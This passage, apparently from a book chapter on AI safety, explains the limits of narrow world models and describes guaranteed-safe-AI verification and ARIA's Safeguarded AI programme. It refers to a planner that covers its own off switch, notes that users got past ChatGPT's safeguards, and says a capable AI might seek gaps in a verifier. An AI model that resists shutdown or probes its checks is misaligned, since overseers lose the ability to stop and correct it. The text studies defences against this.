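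A planner with a bounded task can still have a broad model of the world, however. The planner in the fourth row only had to fetch one cup of coffee, and it still covered its switch. Bounding the task does help in another way, because the robot has no further use for being on once the coffee is on the desk. But if the service runs on a general language model, its world model is as broad as that model's, even when the request is narrow.

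A narrow model excludes bad means, but it also excludes good ones, such as asking Ann's brother to throw the book. People who want better plans will therefore be tempted to widen it. A system can also still do harm that it cannot represent. For example, a robot whose model has no off switch could hang a coat over one by accident.

### Checking an AI system against a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want people to keep an explicit world model for checking what an AI system does. Their approach has three parts:

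- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

For the coffee robot, the specification could be that the off switch stays uncovered. In a finite classical model, a verifier could prove this by induction, as in the blocks-world examples, by showing that the switch starts uncovered and that no permitted action covers it. The proof would hold for every plan, including plans nobody had thought of.

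Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone cannot give this much confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare present-day AI with bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison gives reason to hope that theory can help, but it understates the difficulty of the task because a capable planner, unlike wind and traffic, might search for a weakness that the engineers overlooked.

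Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the world model to include every possible future effect that matters to the specification. Reiter made a similar point about the closed-world assumption, which is safe only if the records are complete. Dalrymple and colleagues soften the requirement in two ways. The model should, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than can happen, and the verifier can work with several models when nobody knows which is right. For example, if nobody knows whether Ann's kitchen has a door to the study, the proof has to hold with and without the door.

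This deals with unknown facts better than with missing vocabulary. Someone still has to think of including doors before the model can represent uncertainty about one. If the coffee robot's world model has no coats, the verifier can validly prove from that model that the switch stays uncovered, but the robot can still hang a coat over it. A planner usually can't plan to use a means missing from its own model, but an AI system may still use one missing from the verifier's model, and the verifier will give no warning. The verifier therefore needs a model that covers everything relevant the AI system could do, including things its designers never imagined. The history of Cyc and of the missing PUSHTHRU suggests how hard such a model is to write by hand. The specification is also difficult to write. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to define formally.

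Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. In May 2026, Ammann set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*, judging timely international agreement on this less likely than before. Because AI had advanced faster than expected, the programme also moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It is due to end in late 2027.

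The first applications are in cybersecurity, a sensible place to start because the rules are explicit in a program's code, much as they are in logical chess. Even there, a proof that nobody can break into a system through its software doesn't cover an intruder who bribes the administrator. Ammann's plan includes tools that check observations against the mathematical model while a system is running and report any mismatch. Such a tool could reveal that the model had left something out, but only after the first sign of it had appeared.
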